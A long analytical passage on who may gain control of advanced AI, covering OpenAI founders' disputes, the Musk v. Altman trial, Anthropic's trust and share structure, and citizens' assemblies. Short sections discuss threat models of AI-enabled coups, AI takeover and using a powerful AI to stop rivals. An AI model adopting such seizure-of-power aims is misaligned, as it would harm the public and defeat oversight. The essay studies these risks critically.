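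His answer to the accountability objection is that elections often make politicians answer to the wrong people. Voters can punish bad decisions only if they notice them, and most voters know little about most laws. Industries affected by a law watch it closely and can fund a politician's next campaign, so politicians who want to stay in office obey them. An assembly chosen by lot would remove this large source of influence because its members would have no campaigns to fund, though it would still need strict rules about bribes and offers of later jobs. The Brazilian result suggests that removing re-election would also remove a useful check on corruption, at least where voters can find out who stole the money.

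The training and the single subject are meant to make up for lack of skill, and the staggered terms ensure that 200 of the 300 members have at least a year's experience. These measures only partly solve the problem of advisers, because whoever chooses the experts has great influence over members who are new to the subject. But an adviser would have to mislead most of the members at once, which is harder than misleading Celestine alone.

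Hélène Landemore, a political theorist, argues in *Democratic Reason* (2013) that a large and varied group can make better decisions than a small group of cleverer people. In *Open Democracy* (2020), she proposes giving randomly chosen assemblies a central place in making laws. Part of her case for groups rests on a formula from the social scientist Scott Page about numerical guesses:

squared error of the group's average = average squared error of its members − variance of their guesses

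Suppose a bridge will cost $100 million, and three amateurs guess 80, 100 and 150. Their average guess is 110, so the group's squared error is 100. The members' average squared error is 967, and the difference of 867 is the variance of their guesses. Three experts who trained together all guess 115. Their average squared error is only 225, but because they all make the same mistake, their group's squared error is also 225, which is higher than the amateur group's 100.

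They win only because their mistakes cancel out. If they had guessed 130, 140 and 150, the group's squared error would have been 1,600. The Delhi students, whose groups ranked desert equipment worse than chance, probably shared some mistaken ideas about deserts. Random selection makes an assembly more varied, but doesn't help with errors that most of the public makes. Many political questions also have no correct answer to average towards, because people disagree about what they want.

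An assembly's size also protects it from bad members. If abusers were as common as in the imaginary town, an assembly of 300 chosen by lot from everyone would contain about 15 of them, who would need 136 allies to pass anything. Even if self-selection raised their share from 5% to 34%, they would hold about 102 seats, a formidable bloc but not a majority. The case for lotteries is therefore much stronger for bodies that debate and vote than for posts where one person has to give orders quickly, such as the command of an army.

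## Who is seeking control of advanced AI, and does their wanting it matter?

Control of the most advanced AI may one day matter more than command of any army. It goes to people who build the systems, pay for them, or run a government that could take them over, without anyone appointing them to it. Some of these people have accused one another for years of wanting too much control, recently under oath, so there is unusually good evidence of what they said they wanted and what they did.

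### Who could end up in control?

No AI company can yet dictate to the others. Cotra (2026) points out in *Could a company overpower nations?* that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have stayed within a few months of each other in what their systems can do. One company's lead could grow much faster if AI systems did most of the research on new AI systems. Cotra also expects every country's military to end up relying on AI to defend against other countries' AI, much as police need cars to catch criminals in cars. Whoever controlled those systems would have power over the military too.

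*AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and rosehadshar, 2025) describes how a small group that controls AI that outperforms humans could use it to seize a country. The more familiar scenario, in which AI takes over by itself, differs only in that the AI wants the power. In a coup the AI only has to obey, so what matters is what the people giving the orders want. Davidson and colleagues consider this danger about as important as an AI takeover and much more neglected.

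*Paths to extreme power concentration* (nonplus, 2026) is a pseudonymous essay from the newsletter of Forethought, a research organization that studies the arrival of advanced AI. It estimates a chance of about 23% that fewer than 25 people end up controlling the future, assuming that superintelligence arrives this century and that its builders solve the alignment problem, meaning that AI systems reliably do what the people in charge of them intend. The figure combines gut estimates with a simple model whose inputs are also gut estimates, so it could easily be far too high or too low.

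Most of the risk involves a head of government. The two most likely routes are an autocracy overtaking the democracies in AI and an elected leader allying with a leading AI company. Routes involving only company leaders add up to about 8%, apparently 8 of the 23 percentage points. According to nonplus, this figure is so low mainly because a government can notice one of its own companies growing too strong and step in.

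Governments may find this harder in future. When CFR, an American foreign-policy think tank, surveyed 350 experts on AI, almost 70% expected the companies building the most capable systems to be the world's most powerful nonstate actors by 2035. Three quarters expected nonstate actors in general to gain leverage over states.

If nonplus is roughly right, keeping power-hungry people out of AI companies would deal directly with about a third of the danger. It would do less about presidents and dictators, who have also won contests for power that were often longer and rougher. But far more is known about what the company founders said to each other in private than about what presidents and dictators said.

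### What OpenAI's founders wrote to each other

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, began in 2015 as a nonprofit. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* includes a message that Sam Altman, now its chief executive, sent to Elon Musk that May. Altman wrote that humanity would almost certainly develop AI whatever anyone did, and that it would be good if someone other than Google got there first. He soon proposed building the first general AI and using it to empower individuals, which he thought was the safest way to distribute it. Musk was worried about DeepMind, the AI company Google had bought, and wrote that it had a "one mind to rule the world philosophy". This was a rival's description of DeepMind and its leader, Demis Hassabis, rather than anything Hassabis had said. The founders therefore justified seeking the power of advanced AI partly by their distrust of a competitor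 who was also seeking it.

By 2017 OpenAI's founders had concluded that they would need billions of dollars for computing, and that a company could raise more than a charity. In an account published while Musk was suing it, OpenAI (2024) says that he demanded a majority of the new company's shares, absolute control and the post of chief executive.

In August 2017, Shivon Zilis, who acted as a go-between, sent Musk notes on what two other OpenAI founders, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, were thinking. According to the notes in *OpenAI Email Archives*, their one non-negotiable demand was an "ironclad agreement" that no single person would have absolute control of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds humans at all kinds of tasks. They seemed willing to accept concentrated control for the first two or three years if something guaranteed that power would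 be spread more widely afterwards. They also wondered whether Musk would let the others overrule him if they all disagreed with him. They would accept Musk having more control only if he gave the company more of his time.

On September 20 Brockman and Sutskever emailed their doubts to both men. Musk had told them that he didn't want to control the final AGI. According to Futurism, they replied that the negotiation had shown absolute control was extremely important to him, and that the proposed structure gave him a path to it. They also reminded him that he claimed to hate being a chief executive, yet insisted on the job so that everyone would know he was in charge.

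They were hardly more comfortable with Altman. Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust* quotes them telling him they hadn't been able to fully trust his judgment during the process. They asked whether AGI was really his primary motivation and how it connected to his political goals. They also didn't understand why the CEO title mattered so much to him.

Musk answered the same day that he had had enough. Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI* reproduces his reply, in which he told the others either to leave and do something on their own or to continue OpenAI as a nonprofit. He said he would stop funding it until they firmly committed to stay, because otherwise he was just a fool paying for their startup. He resigned as co-chair in February 2018. OpenAI set up a profit-making arm in 2019, and Musk founded a competitor, xAI, in 2023.

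Musk may have been feigning reluctance when he insisted on a job he claimed to hate, but he could also have disliked running a company and still believed that nobody else would run it properly. He might have been happy to leave the job to someone else if he had been certain that OpenAI would succeed without him, but OpenAI itself reports that by January 2018 he expected it to fail unless it merged with Tesla, his car company. His conduct therefore fits both a wish for control and a belief that only his control would work.

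Brockman and Sutskever weren't neutral either, because they were bargaining over their own shares and roles. Brockman hoped for an equal split. Their email is good evidence of how Musk and Altman negotiated but weaker evidence of their motives.

### What the trial added

Musk sued in 2024, accusing Altman, Brockman, OpenAI and its investor Microsoft of betraying the nonprofit mission. The case went to trial in Oakland, California, in April 2026. According to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026), Musk presented himself to the jury as the defender of OpenAI's original commitment to safety, while Altman said that Musk had wanted to profit from OpenAI and control it.

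Altman told the court that he and his colleagues had started OpenAI partly because they thought no one person should control AGI, "no matter how good their intents are" (Fortune, 2026). This is the principle of limits rather than the inverse principle, since there is little point in searching for the most reluctant candidate if good intentions don't qualify anyone to control AGI. Yet he and Musk had both competed to be OpenAI's chief executive in its early years.

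According to DW, Altman testified that Musk first proposed taking 90% of the shares and later asked for less, but always for a majority. When the other founders asked what would happen to this control if he died, Musk reportedly said he hadn't thought about it much but might pass it to his children. Altman called the moment "hair-raising". PBS News reports that Musk himself testified that he had initially sought a majority stake and four of the seven board seats, but that his share would have shrunk as OpenAI grew.

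Both men therefore agree that Musk asked for control at the start, but they disagree about whether he would have given it up. KION, a Californian broadcaster, reports that Altman doubted it because, in his experience with startups, leaders rarely give up power over a successful company. Altman also said that Musk refused to sign a contract limiting his control to the early days, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026).

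If Altman's account is accurate, this refusal is better evidence than anything either man said about his wishes. Suppose that control of the company is worth one unit a year to a founder and could last for 20 years. A founder who intends to step back after three years loses nothing by promising this in a contract, while one who intends to stay loses 17 units. Willingness to sign is therefore evidence of a founder's intentions that asking about their desires can't provide. But a sincere founder might also refuse, because nobody could know in 2017 whether three years would be long enough to get the company going.

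Altman's remark about startup leaders applies to Altman too. OpenAI's board dismissed him in November 2023, alleging that he had not been consistently candid with it, but he soon returned to run the company. *Under Threat of Perjury* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) describes testimony from Mira Murati, OpenAI's former head of technology, that Altman told her the company's lawyers had cleared a new model to bypass an internal safety board. She said she didn't believe he was telling the truth. Murati now runs another AI company, so she isn't a disinterested witness. If she is right, the incident is stronger evidence of dishonesty than of a love of power, although a safety board is one of the few things inside a company that can slow down its chief executive.

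The jury rejected Musk's $150 billion suit against OpenAI and Sam Altman (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*). It was ruling on Musk's legal claims, so its verdict doesn't settle whether he or Altman wanted power more.

### Promises to share power

Altman (2026) set out OpenAI's intentions in *Our principles*, published in the month the trial began. He writes that either a handful of companies will control superintelligence or power will be decentralized among people, and that the second is much better. He promises to resist the concentration of power, and wants key decisions about AI to be made through democratic processes, not by AI companies alone.

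Altman's main method is to put AI into the hands of as many people as possible. This spreads "power to" widely, because anyone with a good AI system can do more than before. It spreads "power over" much less, because the company still decides how to train the system, what it will refuse to do and who may use it. Altman also defends buying huge amounts of computing power and bringing more of the supply chain inside the company as steps towards prosperity for everyone. These steps would make the company more powerful whatever its reasons for taking them.

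Altman can imagine periods when OpenAI would give people less freedom in order to make society more resilient, and he promises to be open about when and why its principles change. This flexibility is reasonable in a field that changes so quickly, but it means the principles aren't the ironclad agreement that his co-founders wanted from Musk in 2017. By the standard Altman applied to Musk, a promise to share power counts for little unless somebody else can enforce it, as company boards and trusts are supposed to do.

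### Nobody hands out this power

Athens, Venice and the Coptic Church had posts to fill, so they could decide who was eligible and how to choose among them. People get control of advanced AI by building it, buying it or commanding those who have it, and nobody screens out those who seek it. If people who distrust their own ambition stay out, nobody replaces them with reluctant citizens chosen by lot, and the remaining competitors carry on.

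This is the developers' main defense. An early form of it appears in Altman's email of May 2015, and it closely resembles Plato's argument that good people rule to avoid being ruled by someone worse. But vain people find it as convincing as good people do, and if four companies each believe they are the most careful, at least three are wrong.

Even a company that really is more careful may do harm by joining. Suppose there is a 30% chance of disaster if one of the existing companies wins the race, but only a 10% chance if a new and more careful company does. The newcomer has a one-in-four chance of winning. If joining changes nothing else, the overall risk falls to 25%:

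0.25 × 10% + 0.75 × 30% = 25%

But another competitor may make everyone hurry. The table shows the risk of disaster after the newcomer joins, depending on how much the haste adds to every company's risk and whether the newcomer is right about itself.

| Effect of the extra haste | Newcomer is as careful as it believes | Newcomer is no more careful than the others |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 30% |
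| Raises every risk by a fifth | 30% | 36% |
| Raises every risk by half | 38% | 45% |

The risk is 30% if the newcomer stays out, so joining helps only if the newcomer is right about itself and the haste raises the risks by less than a fifth. These invented figures leave out the possibility that a careful company might discover safety methods that its rivals copy, or persuade a government to regulate every company. They also leave out the money and talent that a new company attracts to the field, which could speed up the race further.

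The defense also assumes that the others will finish the race whatever the newcomer does. In *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, O'Sullivan (2025) criticizes technology leaders for spreading the idea that superintelligence is inevitable and that only they can keep people safe from it. The idea is convenient for anyone who wants to build superintelligence. That doesn't make it false, but companies can help make it true, because each one that enters to stop a rival from winning gives somebody else the same reason to enter. OpenAI's founders wanted to get ahead of Google, and one of them later founded xAI to compete with OpenAI.

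### Seeking power for good reasons

Someone can constantly seek power without desiring it in the sense that counts against them under the inverse principle. An organization that wants to make AI safe will probably try to raise money, influence governments, recruit able students and get its supporters into important jobs, all of which would increase its power. Its members may be entirely sincere, like the would-be health minister who wants to rid the country of measles. But outsiders can't see their motives, and selfish people who wanted power would do much the same things.

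Outsiders therefore tend to judge such a movement by how much power it is gaining. This is sensible, since people who want power usually have a good story about why they need it, but it means that seeking power provokes resistance even when the cause is good. Campaigners for AI safety have met accusations of conspiracy, complaints about billionaires' money and a rival movement that wants AI developed faster and released openly. Some of these critics might have opposed them anyway, but trying to control a technology gives people who would otherwise have ignored the campaigners a reason to fight back.

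While few people thought that control of AI mattered much, a handful of worried researchers could gain a lot of influence over it. Once governments, investors and generals see that it matters, people who are extremely good at winning power struggles will compete for it too. An idealist who dislikes scheming will be at a disadvantage against someone who enjoys it, and may build a powerful company only to lose control of it to such a person.

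Under the most ambitious AI safety plans, even people with good motives who don't enjoy control could end up seeking a great deal of it. Some researchers have discussed using a very capable AI system to stop anyone else from building a more dangerous one. The aim is to prevent a catastrophe, but a private group that did this would need enough power to defy every government in the world, including its own. Asking a government to do it is different, because the people who ask don't end up in charge.

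Nobody can get much done without some power, but a movement can make itself less threatening by informing the public as well as the powerful, and by supporting rules that would also bind its own members. It also helps if members give up the idea that their group must guarantee a good outcome. People who feel personally responsible for saving the world have a reason to control everyone who might get in the way, and any resistance gives them a reason to seek more control.

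But an advocate of AI safety who held back would leave more influence to the companies, which seek power on a much larger scale. The case for restraint is strongest where there is a legitimate institution to strengthen, and weakest where a less careful competitor would get the money instead.

### Would secure power make people better?

Some writers on AI compare a project that gets far ahead of everyone else to the ring in Tolkien's novel, which Frodo couldn't give up in the end. The comparison suggests how power could corrupt someone who began with good intentions. Most people behave decently partly because others reward them for it and punish them when they don't. A person with enough power escapes these pressures, and hears less criticism because people are afraid to offer it. Keeping the power also always looks prudent, because a ruler can share it later but may never get it back after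 sharing it.

In 2026 two writers on AI safety debated what would happen if a superintelligent AI obeyed one person or a small group. One of them was guardedly optimistic, and thought that completely secure power would improve most people. The argument ran like this:

1. Rulers in the past did most of their harm because they feared being overthrown, wanted scarce resources or relied on officials who lied to them.
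2. A ruler with an obedient superintelligence would have no rivals to fear, could make everyone rich at almost no personal cost, and would have an honest and competent adviser.
3. Most people feel at least slightly more goodwill than ill will towards others, so they would be generous once generosity cost them nearly nothing.
4. Such a ruler would have decades or centuries to listen to critics, think again and become wiser.

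The optimist put the chance of a good or very good result at 90% to 99%. The optimist thought the main danger was a truly sadistic or callous ruler, and put the chance of that at 1% to 10% for the people most likely to gain control. The optimist admitted that these were guesses. No ruler in history has been secure in this way, so past tyrants are only indirect evidence for either side.

The optimist also thought spreading such AI widely would be more dangerous than concentrating it. A rifle gives its owner a fixed amount of power, but an AI system that can design better AI systems or new weapons may give its owner increasing power. If millions of people had such a system, everyone's safety would depend on defending against every kind of attack any of them could devise. The alternative would be to watch everybody all the time, and whoever did the watching would have the concentrated power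 that spreading AI was meant to prevent.

The other writer thought that a small elite in control of such AI would mistreat everyone else, and that this danger was more certain than an attack by a lone individual. Defenses improve along with weapons, so an AI system that could threaten the whole world today may be harmless once defenders have better systems. This is plausible for computer viruses and perhaps for germs, but it has to be true of every weapon, because a single one without a good defense could be enough to cause a catastrophe.

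Selection is a serious problem for the optimistic view. The first person to gain secure power will have won an insecure contest for it, and may have learned ruthless habits on the way. Suppose that 1% of people would be monstrous rulers. Someone drawn by lot from the whole population would be monstrous one time in a hundred. If monstrous people were ten times as likely as others to win, the risk would be about 9%:

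(0.01 × 10) ÷ (0.01 × 10 + 0.99) ≈ 0.09

The optimist's own range of 1% to 10% therefore roughly spans the difference in risk between choosing a ruler by lottery and choosing one through a badly biased contest. If a monstrous ruler would rule forever, avoiding a ninefold increase in the risk of getting one is worth a great deal of effort.

Other critics doubted that comfort makes people wise. People often change their minds because something has gone wrong, a friend has left them or they can no longer ignore an argument. An all-powerful ruler could avoid each of these experiences. They could ask the AI to help them become a better person, but they could as easily ask for endless entertainment or for help becoming more devoted to an odd religion. The kind of person they became would also depend on the AI's advice. An AI that constantly pointed out contradictions in the ruler's beliefs would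 produce a different person from one that recommended Confucius, and the ruler might be happy with either outcome.

People who are safe from violence can still worry about what others think of them. Plenty of rich people do, and a ruler might censor critics or reshape a culture to be admired. The optimist accepted that this motive would remain, but thought the easiest way to win admiration would be to improve people's lives. That seems right for a ruler who cares whether the admiration is sincere.

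Davidson and colleagues are much less hopeful, and think that one person taking over the world might be even worse than an AI takeover. The two debaters agreed more than their arguments suggest. Both would prefer not to build superintelligence at all, or to build one with good values of its own, rather than choose between giving it to a few people and giving it to everyone.

The optimist's argument works best for rulers who want wealth, because superintelligence could make them as rich as they liked without taking anything from anyone. It works much less well for people who enjoy control itself, because they would still need other people to obey them, however many machines could do the work. Most of the people who paid for power for its own sake in Pikulina and Tergiman's experiment are surely harmless in ordinary life. But unlimited wealth can't replace the pleasure they were paying for,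 so a desire for power in this strict sense would matter more in a ruler of the world than in a mayor.

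## Could control of AI be given to people who did not seek it?

To give control of advanced AI to people who didn't seek it, reformers would have to create a post, choose someone to fill it, and persuade companies and governments to obey that person. Reformers have suggested assemblies of ordinary citizens, overseers with no financial stake, and spreading AI so widely that no one is in charge. The effect of each proposal would depend on who chooses the people in control, whether power-seekers can get in, what the chosen people are allowed to decide, and who enforces their decisions.

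### An assembly to set the pace

On September 12, 2026, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called for slower improvement of AI models. Altman agreed within hours and Musk wrote that Amodei was right, but the race continued. Hélène Landemore, a political theorist who wants randomly chosen assemblies to help make laws, and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's first digital minister, explain this as one race inside another in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026). American companies and officials argue against binding rules by saying China would win if they slowed down, and neither government wants to be the first to hold back.

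Landemore and Tang compare the situation to a stag hunt, a problem named after a story by Rousseau. Hunters can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts. If any hunter leaves to catch a hare, a small but certain meal, the stag escapes. Every hunter would rather share the stag, and chases a hare only out of fear that another hunter will. The stag stands for a slowdown long enough to make AI safe, and the hare for the lead that one company or country can take by continuing to race.

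Whether a company races can depend on how much it trusts its rivals. Suppose, with invented figures, that a company has three rivals. Holding back is worth 10 to it if all three also hold back and nothing if any of them races, while racing is worth 4 whatever they do. The company should hold back if it thinks there is more than a 40% chance that all three will too. If it thinks each rival is 70% likely to hold back, independently of the others, the chance that all three will is 34%, so it races. If it thinks each is 80% likely to, the chance is 51%, so it holds back.

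Reliable information could therefore end the race without anyone forcing the companies to stop. Landemore and Tang say this takes verification and a witness whom every side believes. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to let outside evaluators see their systems much as employees do. But the companies engage these evaluators and define the danger levels themselves, which won't reassure a rival company, let alone a rival government. Landemore and Tang want the witness to be a citizens' assembly that reflects humanity's diversity and is independent of both the companies and national governments.

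Much depends on whether the race is a stag hunt. If being ahead is worth 12 to one competitor, and a joint slowdown only 10, that competitor will race even when certain that the others would hold back. Someone who enjoys dominating rivals may well have these preferences. The assembly would bring in people who never sought power, but people who did would still run the companies and governments, and the assembly would work only if those people prefer safety to winning. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that the Trump administration has rejected calls for a slowdown, and that Donald Trump told reporters that "whoever wins AI, wins".

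It would also be hard to find members whom every side trusts. If 100 members mirrored the world's population, about 18 would come from India, 17 from China and 4 from the United States, and the American government might not accept such an assembly as neutral. That government might not like an all-American assembly either, since Hendrix found five polls from 2026 in which between 55% and 77% of American adults thought AI was moving too fast or should slow down. Even if the assembly is independent as an institution, a member whose family lives under a government that punishes dissent may vote as that government wishes.

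Drawing the members by lot would keep people from campaigning for a seat, but people who want influence could still be the most likely to accept an invitation, especially when one vote could affect the world's most valuable companies.

### Expertise and speed

Most members would know little about AI at first. If independent evaluators measure how dangerous a model is, the members can concentrate on how much danger is acceptable and who should bear it, questions on which experts have no special authority. But members who don't understand how a safety test can fail may trust a good result too much.

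There is some evidence that non-experts can deal with questions about AI. EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) reports on 40 citizens of French-speaking Switzerland who met in November 2025 and produced 20 proposals. However, advising on AI policy in one region is much easier than telling a company to halt a training run.

Speed is a harder problem, because a dangerous system could spread before an assembly could meet. *What an AI citizens' assembly should and should not decide* suggests convening an assembly before an emergency to set the limits within which officials may act. An assembly might decide, for example, that officials may shut down any system that copies itself onto outside computers. Officials could then act overnight, and another assembly could later review whether they had stayed within the limits. This leaves urgent decisions to officials,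 who may well have sought their posts, but stops them from setting their own limits.

Landemore published a separate plan in August 2026 that takes the shortage of time more seriously. She and Tang had earlier called, with Andrew Sorota, for discussions in as many countries as possible, leading to a global assembly. Their article in Fortune, Landemore, Sorota and Tang (2023), *Why picking citizens at random could be the best way to govern*, placed the idea in a tradition that includes New England town meetings and Indian village assemblies. In Landemore's *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, she says there may no longer be a few years to spare for this, and proposes three stages:

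1. Companies such as OpenAI and Google use their AI models to ask hundreds of millions of people what AI should and shouldn't do. The models turn the answers into a draft within months, with results for each region so that disagreements stay visible.
2. People discuss the draft with each other online, with AI systems chairing.
3. Countries hold citizens' assemblies and, where possible, referendums. A global assembly, ideally convened by the United Nations, then approves, changes or replaces the draft.

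If time runs out, the world still has the draft from the first stage. But the companies run that stage, and its participants select themselves by answering a chatbot's questions. Landemore accepts that the result would have limited legitimacy, but answers that the men who wrote most early democratic constitutions left out women entirely, and that later generations corrected this without discarding the constitutions.

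No court could enforce the final document. Landemore compares it to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which many governments violate but still gives campaigners a standard to hold them to. She also thinks countries and companies that refused to take part would lose access to joint safety research or favorable deals on chips. That would happen only if the countries and companies that control the research and chips had joined.

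### When companies ask the public

AI companies have already asked the public for its views, and Landemore cites their experiments as evidence that her plan could work. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organization, gathered principles from about 1,000 Americans and trained a model on those principles. In some areas its answers were less biased than those of the model trained on Anthropic's own principles. In 2025 an AI interviewer asked nearly 81,000 users of Claude, Anthropic's model, what they wanted from AI. The users came from 159 countries, and the exercise took a week.

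OpenAI's Democratic Inputs to AI program paid ten teams, chosen from nearly 1,000 applicants, to develop ways of consulting the public. Landemore, who advised the program, says it fell far short of what OpenAI's reach could support. Meta held the largest discussions in which participants talked with one another. Almost 6,500 people from 32 countries met online in small groups in 2022 to discuss harassment in virtual reality. Two later forums on AI had more than 1,000 participants each.

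None of these exercises obliged a company to follow the results. Anthropic put the public's principles into a model, which is further than most consultations get. But in January 2026 it published a new constitution for Claude, the document that sets out how the model should behave, and according to Landemore, the process was much the same as for the old one. A small internal team wrote it, with advice from Claude and some outside experts.

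The public in these exercises resembled a focus group more than an Athenian council, because the company chose the subject, decided whom to ask and could ignore the answers. The exercises offered participants no power, so people who love power had little reason to take part. A company could give participants power by promising in advance to adopt whatever they decided within stated limits, and by signing a contract that let an outsider sue if it didn't.

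### The board that dismissed Altman

OpenAI's nonprofit board had the legal authority that these consultations lacked. In 2023 it controlled the for-profit company and chose its own members, and its independent directors held no shares. On November 17, four of the six directors dismissed Altman. OpenAI later reported that a law firm's review had found that the board acted within its powers, but that Altman's conduct had not made dismissal necessary.

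The directors couldn't make the dismissal last. They gave little explanation for it, and Microsoft offered jobs to Altman and any employees who followed him. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave, including Ilya Sutskever, who had voted to dismiss Altman. Many employees had money at stake, because the crisis endangered a planned sale of staff shares. Within five days Altman had agreed to return, and three of the four directors who had removed him lost their seats.

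Whether or not the directors were right about Altman, they could remove him permanently only if enough staff and investors would work with someone else. The company consisted largely of people who could quit, and they preferred Altman.

Automation could change this balance. Altman and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, write in *Built for broad benefit* (2026) that AI systems may be doing a significant fraction of OpenAI's research by March 2028. If AI systems did most of the work, a walkout would disrupt the company less, so a board could more easily replace a chief executive whom the staff liked. But a chief executive could also more easily ignore staff who objected to something dangerous, and would need only the AI systems to follow instructions.

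### Anthropic's trust

Anthropic gave a separate trust the power to elect and remove a majority of its board. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes five trustees who have expertise in areas such as AI safety and national security and are subject to rules meant to keep them from having a financial interest in the company.

A trust with the right to choose most of a company's directors can still lack a majority on the board if one of its seats is empty. According to loops (2026), in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, one of the trust's four board seats became vacant in May 2026, and the trustees still hadn't filled it in early October. That left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by shareholders. The chief executive, Amodei, was one of the shareholders' three and could break most ties, so the trust's directors couldn't have outvoted him.

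Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed before the sale, divides money and votes among five classes of shares:

| Class | Main holders | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors | 49.9% of the general vote | Yes |
| N | Business partners such as Google and Amazon | None on general matters | Yes |
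| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
| T | The trust | Elects most of the board | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | No |

The general vote fills three of the seven seats, so the founders control those. The trust fills the other four, and according to Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*, one of those four needs additional approval. Selling more shares to the public doesn't reduce the founders' 50.1%.

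*Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) describes the filing as giving the trustees no authority over strategy or daily management. But *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (Bilanz, 2026) reports that the trust can stop company decisions. The two descriptions may be compatible. According to loops, before the offering Anthropic had to warn the trust about certain actions, such as giving a sufficiently capable model to someone else. The trustees could then try to prevent the action through the directors they had chosen.

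Other people may be able to override the trustees in turn. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) describes the original terms, under which a large enough majority of shareholders could change the arrangement without the trustees' consent. The majority required would grow over time. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) concludes from the 2026 filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, and that the trust will run Anthropic only once enough founders have left. OpenAI's employees got their way in 2023 by threatening to resign, but Anthropic's employees might not need to, because they have a formal vote on some matters.

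Because public investors can't outvote the founders, the structure gives Anthropic some protection from shareholders who want quick profits, but much less from the pressure to pay its bills. Zinner reports that about $70.7 billion of the company's commitments, nearly all of them for computing, fall due in the twelve months after September 2026. The Irish Times' *After Anthropic’s public debut, will questions be asked about its unique structure?* (2026) predicts that the company will spend its first years on the stock market asking investors for patience. The need to pay for computing gives even a disinterested board a reason to release products quickly.

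### No shares, but plenty of ambition

Existing trustees choose new ones by majority vote, for one-year terms that can be renewed without limit. Someone seeking power can't campaign publicly for a seat, but can try to impress a handful of trustees. Three like-minded trustees out of five could also fill every vacancy with allies, and outsiders would have no obvious way to end their control. Venice used ten rounds of lotteries and votes to stop a small group from doing this.

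The trustees look for experience in government and public affairs. The chair of the trust praised Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former judge on California's supreme court, for his background in law, governance and international affairs in Anthropic's announcement of his appointment as a trustee. The directors the trust has chosen include Reed Hastings, who co-founded Netflix, and Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis. These seem sensible choices for overseeing a large company, but people usually reach such positions by seeking them, and a rule against owning shares doesn't select for reluctance.

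A person with no financial interest in an AI company may still want power. Altman told American senators in May 2023 that he owned no shares in OpenAI and did the job because he loved it. Someone who cares about the results of AI could give that answer, but so could someone who enjoys being in charge.

Banning overseers from owning shares may make power-seekers more common among the candidates who remain. Suppose 100 people are interested in overseeing an AI company: 40 want money, 20 want control and 40 want AI to go well. If the ban drives away the 40 who want money, the people who want control rise from 20% of the group to 33%. The ban is still worthwhile, because an overseer who profits from a risky product has a reason not to stop it. But the trust would need another way to identify people who want control, and tests for dangerous traits are too easy to fake to be enough on their own.

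### Giving AI to everyone

Another approach is to make sure nobody holds decisive control, instead of looking for trustworthy holders. Altman and Pachocki say they want power broadly distributed, and one of OpenAI's three main goals is to give everyone on Earth a personal AGI. They compare AI to electricity, which changed ordinary life as more homes were connected. They also want an international organization that could coordinate action on dangerous AI, including a slowdown when needed.

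In *All Watched Over*, Boaz Barak, a computer scientist who works on AI safety, wants no party, not even a well-meaning AI, to have a monopoly on intelligence. He recalls the Californian hobbyists of the 1970s who helped turn computers from huge corporate machines into something people could own. But he admits that AI has been moving the other way, towards larger and more expensive systems, and that power could become concentrated by default. He thinks people can still choose a different outcome through their laws and institutions.

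Distributing AI widely doesn't require anyone to pick rulers, so nobody can rig the selection, but it also doesn't exclude people who seek power. In the contest between Ann, Ben and Cara, who valued power at 1, 2 and 4, suppose each has an AI assistant that makes effort half as burdensome. Their chances don't change, and Cara, who wants power most, still wins two thirds of the time. Distribution helps only if the losers can use their assistants to resist the winner.

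Access to AI is also different from control of it. If a company let a billion customers share 80% of its computing power equally and kept 20% for its own research, it would have 250 million times as much as any one customer. The customers would have more in total, but they would have to act together, and the company could cut them off. The automated researcher that Altman and Pachocki also plan to build could give OpenAI a large advantage that its customers don't share.

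Customers would be more independent if they could download the models and run them on their own machines. But nobody could then withdraw a model, even if someone found a way to make a terrible weapon with it. If a company runs the models on its own computers instead, it has a way to stop misuse, but it also remains in charge.

Barak doubts that the world can reach a decentralized future by first giving one group control, and compares such plans to revolutions that end in authoritarian rule. If Barak is right, the guarantee against lasting control that two of OpenAI's founders wanted in 2017 would probably have failed.

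### Who would agree to this?

Bodies such as a citizens' assembly or Anthropic's trustees would depend on people who already have power agreeing to give some of it up and not taking it back, because an assembly can't seize a data center and the trustees can't train a model.

The best time to get that agreement is while nobody knows who will win. Suppose four companies each have a 25% chance of gaining sole control of superintelligence, and each values sole control at 100 and a shared arrangement at 40. Competing is worth 25 to each company on average, so all four should prefer to share. If one company's chance rises to 50%, competing is worth 50 to it and it will refuse to share. The leading companies were still within a few months of each other in 2026, which makes an agreement more plausible than it would be after one had pulled far ahead.

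An agreement also needs people who will defend it when a leader breaks it. Members of a randomly chosen assembly usually go home after a few weekends. *AI and Democratic Publics* argues that research on AI and democracy focuses too much on lotteries and deliberation, and should instead study lasting publics and how they shape collective behavior. A union or political party can still organize a strike or an election campaign years after an assembly has dissolved. Such organizations have ambitious leaders, so reluctant assembly members might depend on power-seekers to protect their decisions.

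### Who briefs the members?

The people who organize an assembly can influence it without holding a seat, by choosing the question, the reading material and the experts. For example, if they ask how quickly companies should build superintelligence, the members lose the chance to say that companies shouldn't build it.

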